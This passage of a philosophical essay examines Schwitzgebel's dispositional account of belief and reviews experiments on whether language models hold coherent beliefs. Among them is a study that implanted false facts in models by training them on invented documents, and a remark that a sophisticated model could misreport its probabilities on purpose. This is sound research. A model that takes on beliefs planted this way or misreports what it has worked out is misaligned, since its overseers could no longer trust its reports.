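| Kate panics in an exam, thinks she is guessing, and writes the correct year of Queen Elizabeth's death | 87% | 37% |
| Juliet has good evidence that student athletes are as able as others, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| Jamie has just watched a film about aliens that hatch in taps, and shouts as her friend turns one on (does she know that only water will come out?) | 83% | 30% |
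| Ben drives towards the bridge that he has read is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Tim explains away plain evidence that his wife is having an affair | 87% | 67% |

Overall, 77% said that the character knew and 41% that the character believed. The gap was statistically significant for the first three stories but not for Ben or Tim. When the researchers asked another forty people whether someone can know a thing without believing it, 21 said yes. This is good evidence that the principle isn't obvious to everyone, which is all that Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel claim. Because respondents could only answer yes or no, the results aren't evidence that the characters are in-between believers.

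Schwitzgebel discusses lying only briefly, in a note on sincerity. He suggests that speaking sincerely might require the speaker to judge that what she says is true, rather than to believe it in his broader sense. A judgement here is what a person concludes at a given moment, even if her other dispositions don't match it. If we define lying the same way, Geraldine isn't lying when she tells a friend over lunch that Adam doesn't smoke, because at that moment she sincerely thinks so. She would be lying if she said it at two in the morning, having just concluded that he does. This definition tells us whether someone is lying in many cases where her belief is unclear, although a judgement can also be half-hearted. It is harder to apply to a language model, because we may be unable to tell what the model judges apart from what it tends to output.

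### How far "bald" and "extravert" are good comparisons

Dispositionalists can also reply that a word can be clear and useful without having a sharp boundary. Nobody knows how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but we can still use the word to pick him out in a crowd. No one can say how many parties an extravert has to enjoy, but it's helpful to hear that a new colleague is one. "Extravert" is the closer comparison to "belief", since it also covers many dispositions that people can have in different combinations.

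Belief differs from ordinary vague words, which we can often replace with something exact. Schwitzgebel notes that if it matters whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, we can just give his height. We have no such measurement for Geraldine and can only describe what she says and feels in different situations. When an institution needs a yes-or-no answer, it can set a cut-off, as the law does when it makes people adults at eighteen. A cut-off for belief would be much harder to set, because we would have to decide which dispositions count as well as how many are needed.

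Another difference is that we think Ellen and Geraldine are confused, but we don't think a half-bald man has made a mistake. Schwitzgebel says that the stereotypes for beliefs partly reflect how we think people ought to think and behave, and that we expect Ellen to come to match one of them if she reasons things through. He also agrees with other philosophers that saying "I believe this" partly commits you to living accordingly. If Geraldine tells her husband that she believes Adam, he can fairly complain when she searches Adam's room that evening. He can ask her to make up her mind, but that doesn't mean she had already made it up.

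## Does what someone believes depend on who is asking?

Geraldine's husband can say that she believes their son Adam is innocent if he wants to know whether she will defend Adam at dinner, but not if he wants to know whether she will search Adam's room. A critic could object that other people's interests shouldn't affect what Geraldine believes, just as an astronomer's interests don't affect how many moons Mars has.

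The claim that belief depends on someone's interests can mean three things. The first is that whether it's right to say "she believes that P" varies with what the speaker and his listeners want to know. The second is that her own state of mind varies with what they want to know. The third is that what she believes varies with what she herself stands to lose if she's wrong. Schwitzgebel accepts the first claim but denies the second. The third comes from a separate debate, and nothing in his account commits him to it.

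### The child and the Pilgrims

A child studying for a test reads that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, and she remembers it. But she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans, so she won't conclude that Europeans landed there in 1620, and she may picture the wrong sort of people when she imagines the landing. We might say she believes that the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 if we're discussing how she will do in a quiz on dates, but we probably wouldn't say so if we're wondering whether she can follow a lesson on why English Protestants emigrated.

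Schwitzgebel denies that "the mental state of the child varies with context". The child has the same mix of tendencies whoever is talking about her, and only the best short description of that mix changes.

His definition seems to imply something else. If the context decides how close a match must be, a change of context can apparently change whether she believes it. But whether she believes it is surely a fact about her state of mind, so to be consistent he has to explain how "she believes it" can go from right to wrong when nothing about her has changed.

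### How "tall" works

Whether a word like "tall" applies to someone depends on the standard set by the conversation. A woman of five foot ten is tall when a dressmaker is sorting customers by size but not when a coach is picking a basketball team, though her height is the same.

Contextualism about "believes" is the view that this word works in a similar way. (Keith DeRose and Stewart Cohen, among others, have defended a view of this kind about "knows".) The child's tendencies correspond to the woman's height. When someone says "She believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620", how much each tendency counts and how close a match is needed depend on the conversation. The sentence is true if her tendencies, weighted in that way, match the stereotype closely enough. Ellen's scores were calculated like this, with one set of weights for a debate and another for her spoken Spanish. Speakers don't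 need to think about weights, any more than the dressmaker has to think about inches, because the purpose of the conversation is usually obvious.

The comparison with "tall" is imperfect, because context can change which of two people comes closer to believing something, but not which of them is taller. Suppose a classmate knows who the Pilgrims were and would pick 1620 from a list, but can't produce the date unprompted. The first child comes closer to believing that the Pilgrims landed in 1620 for a quiz without prompts, but the classmate probably comes closer for a class discussion. "Fit" is a better comparison, since whether a sprinter is fitter than a hiker depends on what you need them to do. So a listener has to work out which dispositions the speaker cares about as well as how many are enough. This is harder because English has no phrase for "believes it as far as the date goes" that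 is as handy as "tall for a gymnast".

Schwitzgebel can also be read as keeping the truth of the sentence fixed. He often writes about how accurate or apt a description is, and a rough description can be good enough for one purpose but not for another. If a drive takes fifty-six minutes, "It takes an hour" is fine for a dinner guest but could mislead someone working out the latest time to leave for the airport. On this reading, it's never strictly true that the child believes the Pilgrims landed in 1620, but it's close enough for the quiz. Schwitzgebel suggests in his 2013 paper that perhaps all our descriptions of attitudes are "imperfect approximating shorthand". He might say he believes that a man called Girard is a buffoon, when his opinion is more complicated and "buffoon" is just the best short description he can give.

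Contextualism fits Schwitzgebel's definition of belief, and the rough-description reading fits his advice to say neither that Ellen has the belief nor that she lacks it. On both views, the child's state of mind stays the same whoever is asking.

### When two people disagree about the child

Suppose a quiz coach says, "She believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620," and a history tutor replies, "No, she doesn't. She has no idea who they were." According to contextualism, they could both be right if they were talking to different people about different things. On the rough-description reading, the coach's statement is close enough to the truth for his purposes, but the tutor is right that it isn't strictly true. Here, though, they are talking to each other, and the tutor's "No" seems to contradict the coach.

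The coach and the tutor may be talking past each other because they have different dispositions in mind, like philosophers who give opposite answers about Ellen. The coach may accept that the child can't say who the Pilgrims were, and the tutor may accept that she'll get the date right.

Schwitzgebel analyses a well-known philosophical dispute along these lines. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps isn't H2O but a different compound that nobody there can tell from water. Wayne on Earth and Dwayne on Twin Earth are otherwise identical, molecule for molecule. Many philosophers say that Wayne has beliefs about water and Dwayne doesn't. Schwitzgebel agrees that this seems right when we attend to the dispositions the two men don't share. For example, only Wayne is disposed to regard a glass of water as the same kind of stuff he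 drank as a child. But suppose both men are engineers on large water-treatment projects and someone miraculously swaps them. If Wayne's colleagues worry about whether Dwayne can continue the work, it seems right to reassure them that his opinions about water treatment are exactly the same as Wayne's. Schwitzgebel can explain both reactions because each emphasises different dispositions, whereas philosophers who insist on one answer for every occasion have to explain one of them away.

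Some disputes don't go away like this. Suppose a colleague of Juliet's says she believes that all races are equally intelligent, and one of her black students says she doesn't. They might agree about everything Juliet says and how she marks essays, and still not be satisfied with "you mean it one way and I mean it another", because they are arguing about which of her dispositions ought to count. A contextualist can treat this as a real disagreement about what standard their shared conversation should use. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, gives the student some support by arguing on practical grounds that endorsing a statement isn't enough for believing it.

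Reports of what someone else said are harder for the contextualist. Suppose the tutor tells the child's parents, "The coach said she believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620." The parents want to know whether their daughter understands what she is learning, and by that standard the claim is false. But what the coach said was true, so on the contextualist view the tutor seems to have misreported him while repeating his exact words. Some words do work this way. If the coach says "I'm tired", the tutor can't report it by saying "The coach said that I'm tired", and every competent speaker knows to change the pronoun. But nobody thinks of changing "believes", which a critic could take as evidence that its meaning doesn't vary.

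The trouble with this argument is that we also repeat "tall" unchanged. Suppose a scout tells the basketball coach, "The dressmaker said she's tall," and the coach drives across town to find a woman of five foot ten. He'll be annoyed with the scout for not asking what the dressmaker meant, but he won't think the dressmaker made a mistake. So repeating a word unchanged isn't good evidence that its standard is fixed. The example does point to a practical problem, because the parents can ask the tutor what the coach was talking about, but someone who reads "believes that the Pilgrims landed in 1620" in an old school report can't.

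### Who describes the describer?

If the coach's purposes help determine whether it's right to say that the child believes something, we can ask what makes it true that he has those purposes. He wants to know how she'll do in the quiz. Wanting is an attitude, and Schwitzgebel's account covers all attitudes. So the coach wants this only if he matches, in appropriate respects, the stereotype for wanting it, and which respects are appropriate depends on the purposes of whoever is describing him. That person's purposes are attitudes too, so whether they have them seems to depend on the purposes of a third describer, and so on without end.

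Part of the reply is that Schwitzgebel isn't trying to explain attitudes in terms of something else, so he can mention the coach's wants as freely as a believer's other beliefs. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, which is that each attitude depends on another person's attitude, not just that describing one requires mentioning the other.

A better reply is that a describer's purposes matter only in mixed cases. Someone with every disposition in a stereotype counts as having the attitude in any context. If the coach has entered the child for the quiz, keeps testing her on dates and would be upset if she lost, he wants to know how she'll do, whoever describes him. Hardly anyone has them all, so Schwitzgebel has to extend this to people who come very close. That seems reasonable, since no ordinary purpose would make us doubt that this coach cares about the quiz.

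The coach's purposes affect what his words mean even if nobody describes them. Similarly, the dressmaker's standard for "tall" depends on what she is doing, even if nobody has ever thought about it. If the coach isn't sure whether he cares about the quiz or the child's education, it will be equally unclear what he means by "She believes it". This makes belief vaguer but doesn't start a regress.

On Schwitzgebel's account, the child can have beliefs even when nobody is asking about her. It would be absurd if she stopped believing that she has a brother whenever her family and teachers were busy, or if a hermit believed nothing. As with the bowling ball full of custard, there can be a stereotype for a belief that nobody has ever considered, so a hermit could match one perfectly without anyone knowing.

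The child's belief about the Pilgrims is less simple because her dispositions are mixed. When nobody is asking, "she believes it" is still a good description of them for a quiz and a bad one for a history lesson. Asking whether she believed it regardless of purpose is like asking whether the woman of five foot ten is tall while she is alone in the desert. We can give the woman's height, or we can say that she is tall for one purpose and not for another.

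The child will write "1620" whether or not her teacher would call it a belief, because neither her tendency to write it nor whatever in her brain produces it depends on anyone's interests. This answers the objection that belief can't depend on a bystander's interests because it explains what people do when no one is watching.

### When the believer has something to lose

Many philosophers have argued that a person's practical situation affects what she knows or is justified in believing, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Weatherson (2005), in *Can We Do Without Pragmatic Encroachment?*, traces this effect to belief itself. In his main example, two travellers, Harry and Louise, want to go to the fifth station on a line, where local trains stop and express trains don't. They see a train about to leave and hear a passenger say that it's a local, which is good but not overwhelming evidence.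 If they board and it's a local, they'll get home a few minutes early. If it's an express, they'll have to come back and will be a few minutes late. They can also wait for the next train, which they can see is a local. Getting home early or late matters little to Louise, but if Harry is late he'll miss the start of his daughter's football match, and she'll be very upset.

Weatherson says both might reasonably be about 90 per cent confident that the train is a local. He doesn't assign values to the outcomes, so those in the table are only illustrations.

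| | Louise | Harry |
|---|---|---|
| Value of boarding if the train is a local | 3 | 3 |
| Value of boarding if it is an express | −3 | −100 |
| Value of waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value of boarding at 90% confidence | 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 100 = −7.3 |
| What she or he prefers | board | wait |
| What she or he prefers on the supposition that it is a local | board | board |

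According to Weatherson, to believe that P is to treat P as true when deciding what to do. More exactly, someone believes that P if supposing P changes none of her preferences between the relevant options, including her preferences given other things she is considering. Supposing that the train is a local makes no difference to Louise's preference, but it reverses Harry's. So Louise believes that it's a local and Harry doesn't, although they are equally confident. With these values, Harry would prefer to board only if he were more than 97 per cent confident that the train is a local.

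The relevant options are those that are open to the person and that she takes seriously. Without this limit, hardly anyone would believe anything. Weatherson is sure that a statue won't wave back at him. But he would accept a bet that won him eternal life in paradise if it waved and lost him a penny if it didn't, and he would refuse that bet if he took for granted that the statue would stay still. He keeps his belief because nobody is offering him the bet. He also says that the options have to be the believer's, not those of the person describing her. On his view, Harry doesn't believe that the train is a local, whether the guard or Harry's daughter asks.

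It is hard to accept that someone could gain or lose a belief just because the stakes have changed. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, describe Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam but wouldn't bet her life on it to win a penny. On a view like Weatherson's, she would stop believing it as soon as somebody offered her the bet. They also describe Sarah, whose friend Hannah has left almond butter, tuna and peanut butter sandwiches in the fridge and told her that the one on the right is almond butter. Sarah is eating alone, and she prefers almond butter to tuna and tuna to peanut butter. As her preference for almond butter over tuna fades, it eventually stops being worth the risk of picking up the peanut butter sandwich by mistake. On a view like Weatherson's, she would then stop believing that the sandwich on the right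 is almond butter, just because her preference had weakened.

Ross and Schroeder propose that believing something involves an automatic tendency to treat it as true in one's reasoning, and that high stakes can override this tendency without removing it. When a guest without allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah hands over the sandwich on the right. When her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, asks for a sandwich, she gives him the tuna, which she can recognise by sight. She can still believe what Hannah told her, even though acting on it would be reckless. Ross and Schroeder accept for the sake of argument that Sarah doesn't know in the nephew's case which sandwich is on the right, and they explain this by saying that she wouldn't be justified in relying on her belief there.

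Weatherson has since softened his view a little. In a chapter called *Belief*, Weatherson (2024) imagines Stubbie, who uses his street directory for hiking and takes ordinary knowledge for granted however much is at stake. Weatherson thinks this is irrational, but he accepts that Stubbie's beliefs stay the same throughout, so beliefs don't have to change with a person's interests. He still thinks a normal person's beliefs do. Someone playing for high stakes switches from taking a fact for granted to thinking it probable, and can easily switch back. But he is much less confident about this than about most of the book.

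Schwitzgebel can describe Harry and Louise without taking a side. Both tend to board when little depends on being right and wait when a lot does, as Louise would if it were her daughter's match. So they match the stereotype for believing that the train is a local about equally well, and only their situations differ. A friend who wants to know who will get on the train might say that Louise thinks it's a local and Harry doesn't. The same friend might say that both think it's a local if he wants to know what each would tell a stranger who asked which train it was. Weatherson would accept the first description and reject the second.

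On Schwitzgebel's account, anything that changes a person's dispositions can change what she believes, so the stakes could still change what Harry believes if worrying about the match made him doubt the passenger. Schwitzgebel also lets us describe dispositions narrowly, as when he says that Carlos is disposed today to get angry if his car doesn't start. If we looked only at how Harry is disposed to act this afternoon, he would differ from Louise. So Schwitzgebel's account allows Weatherson's verdict but doesn't require it.

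### How much the describer can choose

The describer's purposes therefore affect which of a person's tendencies the describer emphasises, but don't create any tendencies. However much the coach wants the child to believe that the Pilgrims landed in 1720, he can't truthfully say that she does, because she has none of the tendencies that go with that belief. This kind of dependence on the describer seems harmless as long as people can ask one another what they want to know.

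The looseness in Schwitzgebel's account would be more damaging if most cases were mixed. His 2002 defence of it assumes that mixed cases are unusual, but by 2013 he was suggesting that being in between "might even be our usual condition". The main examples in the 2013 paper are gratitude and attitudes about race, rather than beliefs about whether there is beer in the fridge. His account can therefore give the same answer about the beer whoever is asking, but often can't do so about whether someone is grateful to an old friend.

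The describer may also have a stake in the answer. When Juliet describes her own beliefs, it suits her to give most weight to what she sincerely says. Schwitzgebel warns that if we define belief by what people endorse, we encourage "noxiously comfortable self-portraits". He needs this warning because if describers could freely choose what to emphasize, Juliet could call herself an egalitarian whenever she liked. He objects that the people around her generally care more about how she treats them than about what she endorses. That is a good reason for her to give more weight to her marking, but it doesn't determine how much more.

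## How closely do current models match?

We need evidence about which tendencies a language model has, because someone describing it can choose which ones to emphasise but can't give it ones it lacks. Schwitzgebel's conclusion that models don't generally meet his five conditions for belief* rests on a few conversations in 2023 and early 2025. Since then, researchers have measured more systematically whether a model's answers, decisions and inferences fit together as a believer's would. No experiment covers the whole stereotype, and none can show whether a model feels surprised.

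Quiz questions are the easiest way to test a model. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) borrowed Schwitzgebel's condition about consistent answers and scored models on how accurate and logically coherent their answers were. Models could be coherent on the questions chosen, but the paper acknowledges that whether this is evidence of belief depends on whether answering questions is a good measure of belief. A model might answer every question correctly and then ignore its answers when it makes a decision, like the man who says there is beer in his fridge but never looks there. In newer experiments, researchers therefore compare what a model says with what it decides.

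### Sixteen questions about one patient

A doctor who thinks a patient probably has kidney disease would give a high figure when a colleague asks how likely it is, order a test, and accept a bet on it at reasonable odds. Once we know one of these responses, we can usually predict the others. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the same is true of nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

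They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a United States health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In this party game, a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. In the third, the model read about a social-science survey experiment with two conditions and judged which condition produced the higher average result.

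For each case the researchers collected sixteen outputs. Three gave the likelihood of the event, as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice among five ranges. The other thirteen were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening the patient, and the other twelve came from wording the decision in three ways at each of four levels of risk. Each row of the table gives three instructions that are equivalent for someone who wants only the best expected result.

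| Screen if the chance of disease is at least... | Accept a bet that... | Treat missing a sick patient as... |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | wins 2 points or loses 1 | 2 times as bad as a needless test |
| 20% | wins 4 points or loses 1 | 4 times as bad |
| 10% | wins 9 points or loses 1 | 9 times as bad |
| 5% | wins 19 points or loses 1 | 19 times as bad |

For example, if the chance of disease is 20 per cent, the bet in the second row has an expected value of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, so it is worth taking whenever the chance is higher.

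Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all sixteen outputs for a case. It runs from 0 to 1, and they read it as the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, or that the player is a werewolf. For each yes-or-no decision j, their main equation is

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

The left side is the logit of the probability that the model answers yes to decision j, given z. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The number αⱼ sets how readily the model answers yes, and βⱼ, which must be positive, sets how strongly its answer depends on z. The more the model believes that the patient is ill, the more likely it is to answer yes, and the log odds of a yes rise linearly with the log odds of the belief.

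Suppose that αⱼ is 1.39 and βⱼ is 2. The model answers yes 20 per cent of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. Its cut-off is one third, but it often answers yes below that and no above it. If we raise βⱼ to 10 and keep the same cut-off, the chance of a yes is about 0.1 per cent when z is 0.2 and 99.9 per cent when z is 0.5. Strong models came closer to this second pattern. Weak models answered yes only slightly more often as z rose, and their answers were very noisy.

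The test is informative only because the equation is this simple. If z could relate to the outputs in any way, one number could encode any behaviour. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers and fitting a curve instead of a straight line, but neither change improved the predictions. These results are compatible with Schwitzgebel's claim that one number is often too little to describe a believer. Geraldine needs more than one because her reactions change with her mood and with who is asking, whereas all sixteen outputs here were written answers about one event.

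The researchers fitted the equation on about four fifths of the cases. For each remaining case, they estimated z from the three reports alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then estimated z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the reports. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance, which is the fraction of pairs of cases that the prediction put in the right order, counting only pairs in which the model's actual responses differed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

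The most capable models had concordances of about 0.8 to 0.95. A concordance of 0.9 means that if we pick one patient whom the model chose to screen and one whom it didn't, we could tell which was which from its reports of how likely the disease was nine times out of ten. Less capable models scored much lower, roughly in order of their general ability. The gap was wider when Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation on two domains and tested it on the third, since only the strongest models remained predictable. Some weak models were also scored on an easier set of cases, because Smolin and Wilder dropped any case in which one of the sixteen answers was in the wrong format. They kept only 63 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf cases.

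Concordance depends only on order, so a model that always reported half the probability it acted on could still score 1. Smolin and Wilder also worked out the value of z at which each model switched from no to yes, and compared it with the cut-off in the instructions. Weaker models switched at different points depending on whether the decision was presented as a threshold, a comparison of costs or a bet, and they often needed a higher z before accepting a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model can still have a degree of belief without holding it as a probability, which is true of most people who think something is "pretty likely". They don't call the reluctance to bet irrational, and a cautious person might share it.

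This experiment is a far better test than a quiz of whether a model uses what it reports. It doesn't test whether the model would raise the subject unprompted, keep its opinion under pressure or draw conclusions about anything else. A risk calculator that calculated a probability from a patient's age and blood pressure, then applied whatever threshold someone typed in, would have almost perfect concordance on the kidney cases. Similarly, Wilder writes in a blog post, *do llms have beliefs*, that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. But the calculator couldn't play Werewolf or conclude that a patient with failing kidneys should be careful with ibuprofen. A high score is good evidence that a model matches one part of the stereotype, but it doesn't show how much the other parts matter.

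### Betting against one's own forecast

Older models did much worse on a related test. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely the events in open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus were to happen. They then gave each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its own beliefs. For example, a model that is 70 per cent confident should bet on yes if the market's probability is 60 per cent. The seven models, released in 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each bet on the side that fitted its confidence at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than the right one.

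Bad arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the bets, since most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin. Deference to the market doesn't explain them well either. A forecaster who sees the market at 60 might lower her own figure from 70 to 65, but she would still bet on yes, and if she deferred completely she would have no reason to bet at all. When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising winnings to a more cautious one, 85 to 90 per cent of the bets stayed on the same side. So the bets came from something consistent other than the confidence the models had reported.

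A bet depends on what the bettor wants as well as on what she believes, as in Chisholm's point about umbrellas. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work finding that models tend to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specifies. A model with a strong tendency to avoid betting on disasters would bet against its own forecast of an earthquake even if it had a single, consistent opinion about the earthquake. If that is what happened, the experiment found a failure to follow instructions about goals, and following such instructions isn't part of the stereotype for believing that an earthquake is likely.

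Other evidence from the same period is more favourable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) compared models' estimates of their chances of succeeding at tasks with their decisions about which contracts to accept, and found the decisions approximately rational given the estimates. Pal and colleagues measured confidence partly from the probability that a model assigned to the single letter T or F, whereas Smolin and Wilder told the models to reason before answering. These experiments don't show how much of the improvement comes from better models and how much from a fairer test.

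In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for a subtler gap between the probabilities a model states and the decisions it makes. They gave four medical tasks to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two reasoning levels), and collected probabilities and decisions separately. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30 per cent chance of heart disease but diagnoses only the first group. If the disease turns out to be more common in that group, the model's decisions reflected information missing from its stated probabilities. The study found this kind of gap in all sixteen combinations of model and task.

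The gap varied between models. Adding a model's decisions to its stated probabilities reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 or 6 per cent for the others. For DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the uncertainty range included no reduction. Yamin and colleagues call the gap small for the strongest models. That seems fair if we only want a rough explanation of why a model made a diagnosis, but someone checking whether a model hides what it has worked out would want to know why there is any gap.

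Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted steadily in one direction as the stated probability rose. The shift was clear in nine of the sixteen combinations, might have been flat in places in six, and went the wrong way in one (Llama 4 Scout on feverish children). Passing both tests would show only that a model behaves like some roughly rational agent who really holds the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues accept that a sophisticated model could pass while misreporting on purpose. Investigators can check for this as they would check Joe's denial that he has beer, by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the rest of the pattern appears, but a test confined to one kind of task doesn't do that.

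### Probabilities that don't add up

A believer's degrees of confidence should also fit together. Suppose a model thinks that half of a group of patients smoke, and puts the chance of heart disease at 40 per cent for the smokers and 10 per cent for the rest. Then it should put the chance for the whole group at 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 per cent. Yamin and colleagues found that models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical program that had learned from the true probabilities for each task. Models whose stated probabilities fit their decisions well didn't necessarily do well on this test.

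Pal and colleagues tested how models respond to new evidence. They showed each model part of a patient's record, obtained its probability that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and obtained a new probability. Bayes' theorem determines what the new probability should be, given the first one and the model's own estimates of how likely the extra evidence would be in people with and without diabetes. The closest model, Llama 3.1 8B, typically missed that value by about 24 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed it by about 50. For every model except GPT-4o, the new probability predicted the actual diagnosis less well than the first.

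*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about treating departures from Bayes' theorem as damaging. The paper compares several ways in which a model can take evidence into account. Some came close to what the theorem requires, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, and the rules of thumb often produced better results on the task that followed. The paper concludes that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world, so combining them correctly carries the error forward. Similarly, a doctor whose textbook has the wrong figures may do better by remembering her last fifty patients than by calculating from the book.

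So breaking Bayes' theorem is weak evidence against having a belief. The everyday stereotype includes becoming more confident when good evidence comes in, but hardly anyone expects a believer to get the size of the change right, and people break the rules of probability too. The finding that more evidence made the forecasts worse is more troubling, but it applies to models of 2024 and 2025 that had to answer with a single letter. The trend is also towards more coherence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* compared models from five families and found that larger and more capable ones came closer to changing their probabilities as Bayes' theorem requires.

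### A cake at 450 degrees

Researchers can also study belief by trying to give a model a new belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe 24 false statements, including that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). Their most successful method was to train Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which a given statement was true. They also tried writing a persuasive prompt and editing the numbers inside the model that seemed to store the fact.

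They then checked how widely the models used the false statement. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. None of these tasks mentioned the correct temperature for a cake, so they test inference and spontaneous use, unlike the sixteen outputs about a patient. Models trained on the documents generally worked from the false statement, as did models given the persuasive prompt, but directly edited models did badly.

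The researchers challenged the models by telling them that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the false statement over four turns. The prompted models often gave the statement up, like someone who has only been playing along. The trained models mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Letting a different trained model, Qwen3 32B, reason for longer didn't consistently make it less committed to the false statements.

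Plausibility mattered a great deal. A model would accept that a golfer had turned down a lucrative contract, but it accepted much less reliably that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The gravity model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as the mistake when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. This is close to Ellen's case. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's calculations can say that it believes the false law, while someone who wants a proofreader can say that it doesn't.

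Slocum and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each answer fitted the false statement or the true one, and they left out ambiguous answers. If three answers fit the false statement, one fits the true one and six are ambiguous, the model scores 75 per cent. This makes sense for finding out which statement a model favours, but Schwitzgebel would count the ambiguous answers as signs of in-between belief. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a model had no settled tendency either way.

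Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce in the model. An ordinary probe classed most of the implanted statements as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model, could separate most of the false implants from genuine facts, but not the most plausible ones. This difference matters to a representationalist, but to Schwitzgebel only if it affects what the model does. Slocum and colleagues warn that a model may represent two statements differently without disbelieving either. For instance, the difference might come from the invented documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

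Researchers can test inference without implanting anything, by checking whether a model is right about related facts. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) treats a belief as structured if the model consistently answers both the main question and questions about related facts correctly. This distinguishes a memorised answer from one connected to other beliefs. But a person who believes that the Earth is flat, and accepts everything that follows from it, would fail this test even though her beliefs are consistent with one another. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues object more generally, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, that tests using questions with known answers mix up a model's consistency with its skill at the task. Strong models may therefore do better on consistency tests partly because they are better at answering the questions.

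### Who gives way when challenged?

The cake model kept to its claim, whereas in the conversations that Sokol and colleagues ran, every model eventually abandoned or suspended judgment on an obvious truth. The two results are compatible because the methods differed. Slocum and colleagues stopped after four turns and had the second model point out contradictions, while Sokol and colleagues could continue for twenty turns and tried appeals to friendship and general doubts about what a model can know. A model may resist arguments about cakes better than appeals to trust. Neither experiment shows how long a belief has to last, and a person who never gave way to any argument would match the stereotype of a fanatic.

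Someone who is sure of an answer should be harder to shift than someone who is guessing. To test whether this holds for models, Pal and colleagues told them that their answers were wrong and measured whether they kept confident answers more often than less confident ones, on a scale from −1 (always the reverse) to +1 (always as expected). GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. But by one measure of confidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on a set of factual questions, so it changed its answers more readily when it was surer of them.

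An earlier study, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024), asked models to reconsider their answers and found that the second answers were often less accurate overall than the first. It concluded that the models of the time had no internally coherent sense of confidence. GPT-4o's 0.84 suggests that this was too sweeping for at least some 2024 models, since a tendency to defend confident answers is part of having a sense of confidence. But the 0.84 measures only that part, and GPT-4o bet against its own forecasts more often than not.

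### Is it the model or the instance that believes?

All these scores describe "the model", but each answer comes from a particular instance of it. Smolin and Wilder tested how much the difference matters. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about cases, such as how likely a certain player was to be a werewolf, and saved five separate passages of reasoning for each case. They then continued from each passage five times, asking for a probability. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 probabilities per model per domain.

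Answers that followed the same passage of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different passages. The passage accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities given for a single case. Two instances given the same transcript might reason differently and disagree about whether to suspect Jamie. The researchers usually predicted an instance's decisions better from probabilities stated after the same passage than from those stated after a different one. But probabilities from a different passage usually still helped, so instances of one model also tend to share opinions.

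So some beliefs belong to the model and others to its instances. We can ascribe the belief* about Paris to the model, since its instances share it. But the model has no opinion about Jamie before it reads the transcript, only a tendency to form roughly similar opinions each time it does. If two instances disagreed about Jamie, we wouldn't ascribe both opinions to the model, just as we wouldn't say that a medical school believed both things if two of its graduates read the same notes and disagreed.

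Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts, so that the first answer wouldn't influence the second. But if two instances of a model can reason their way to different opinions, part of the gap between the stated probabilities and the decisions may be disagreement between instances, as if we had asked one doctor for the odds and another for the diagnosis. That would make each instance look less consistent than it was. It would also make the strongest models' concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 more impressive, because they reached it across separate prompts.

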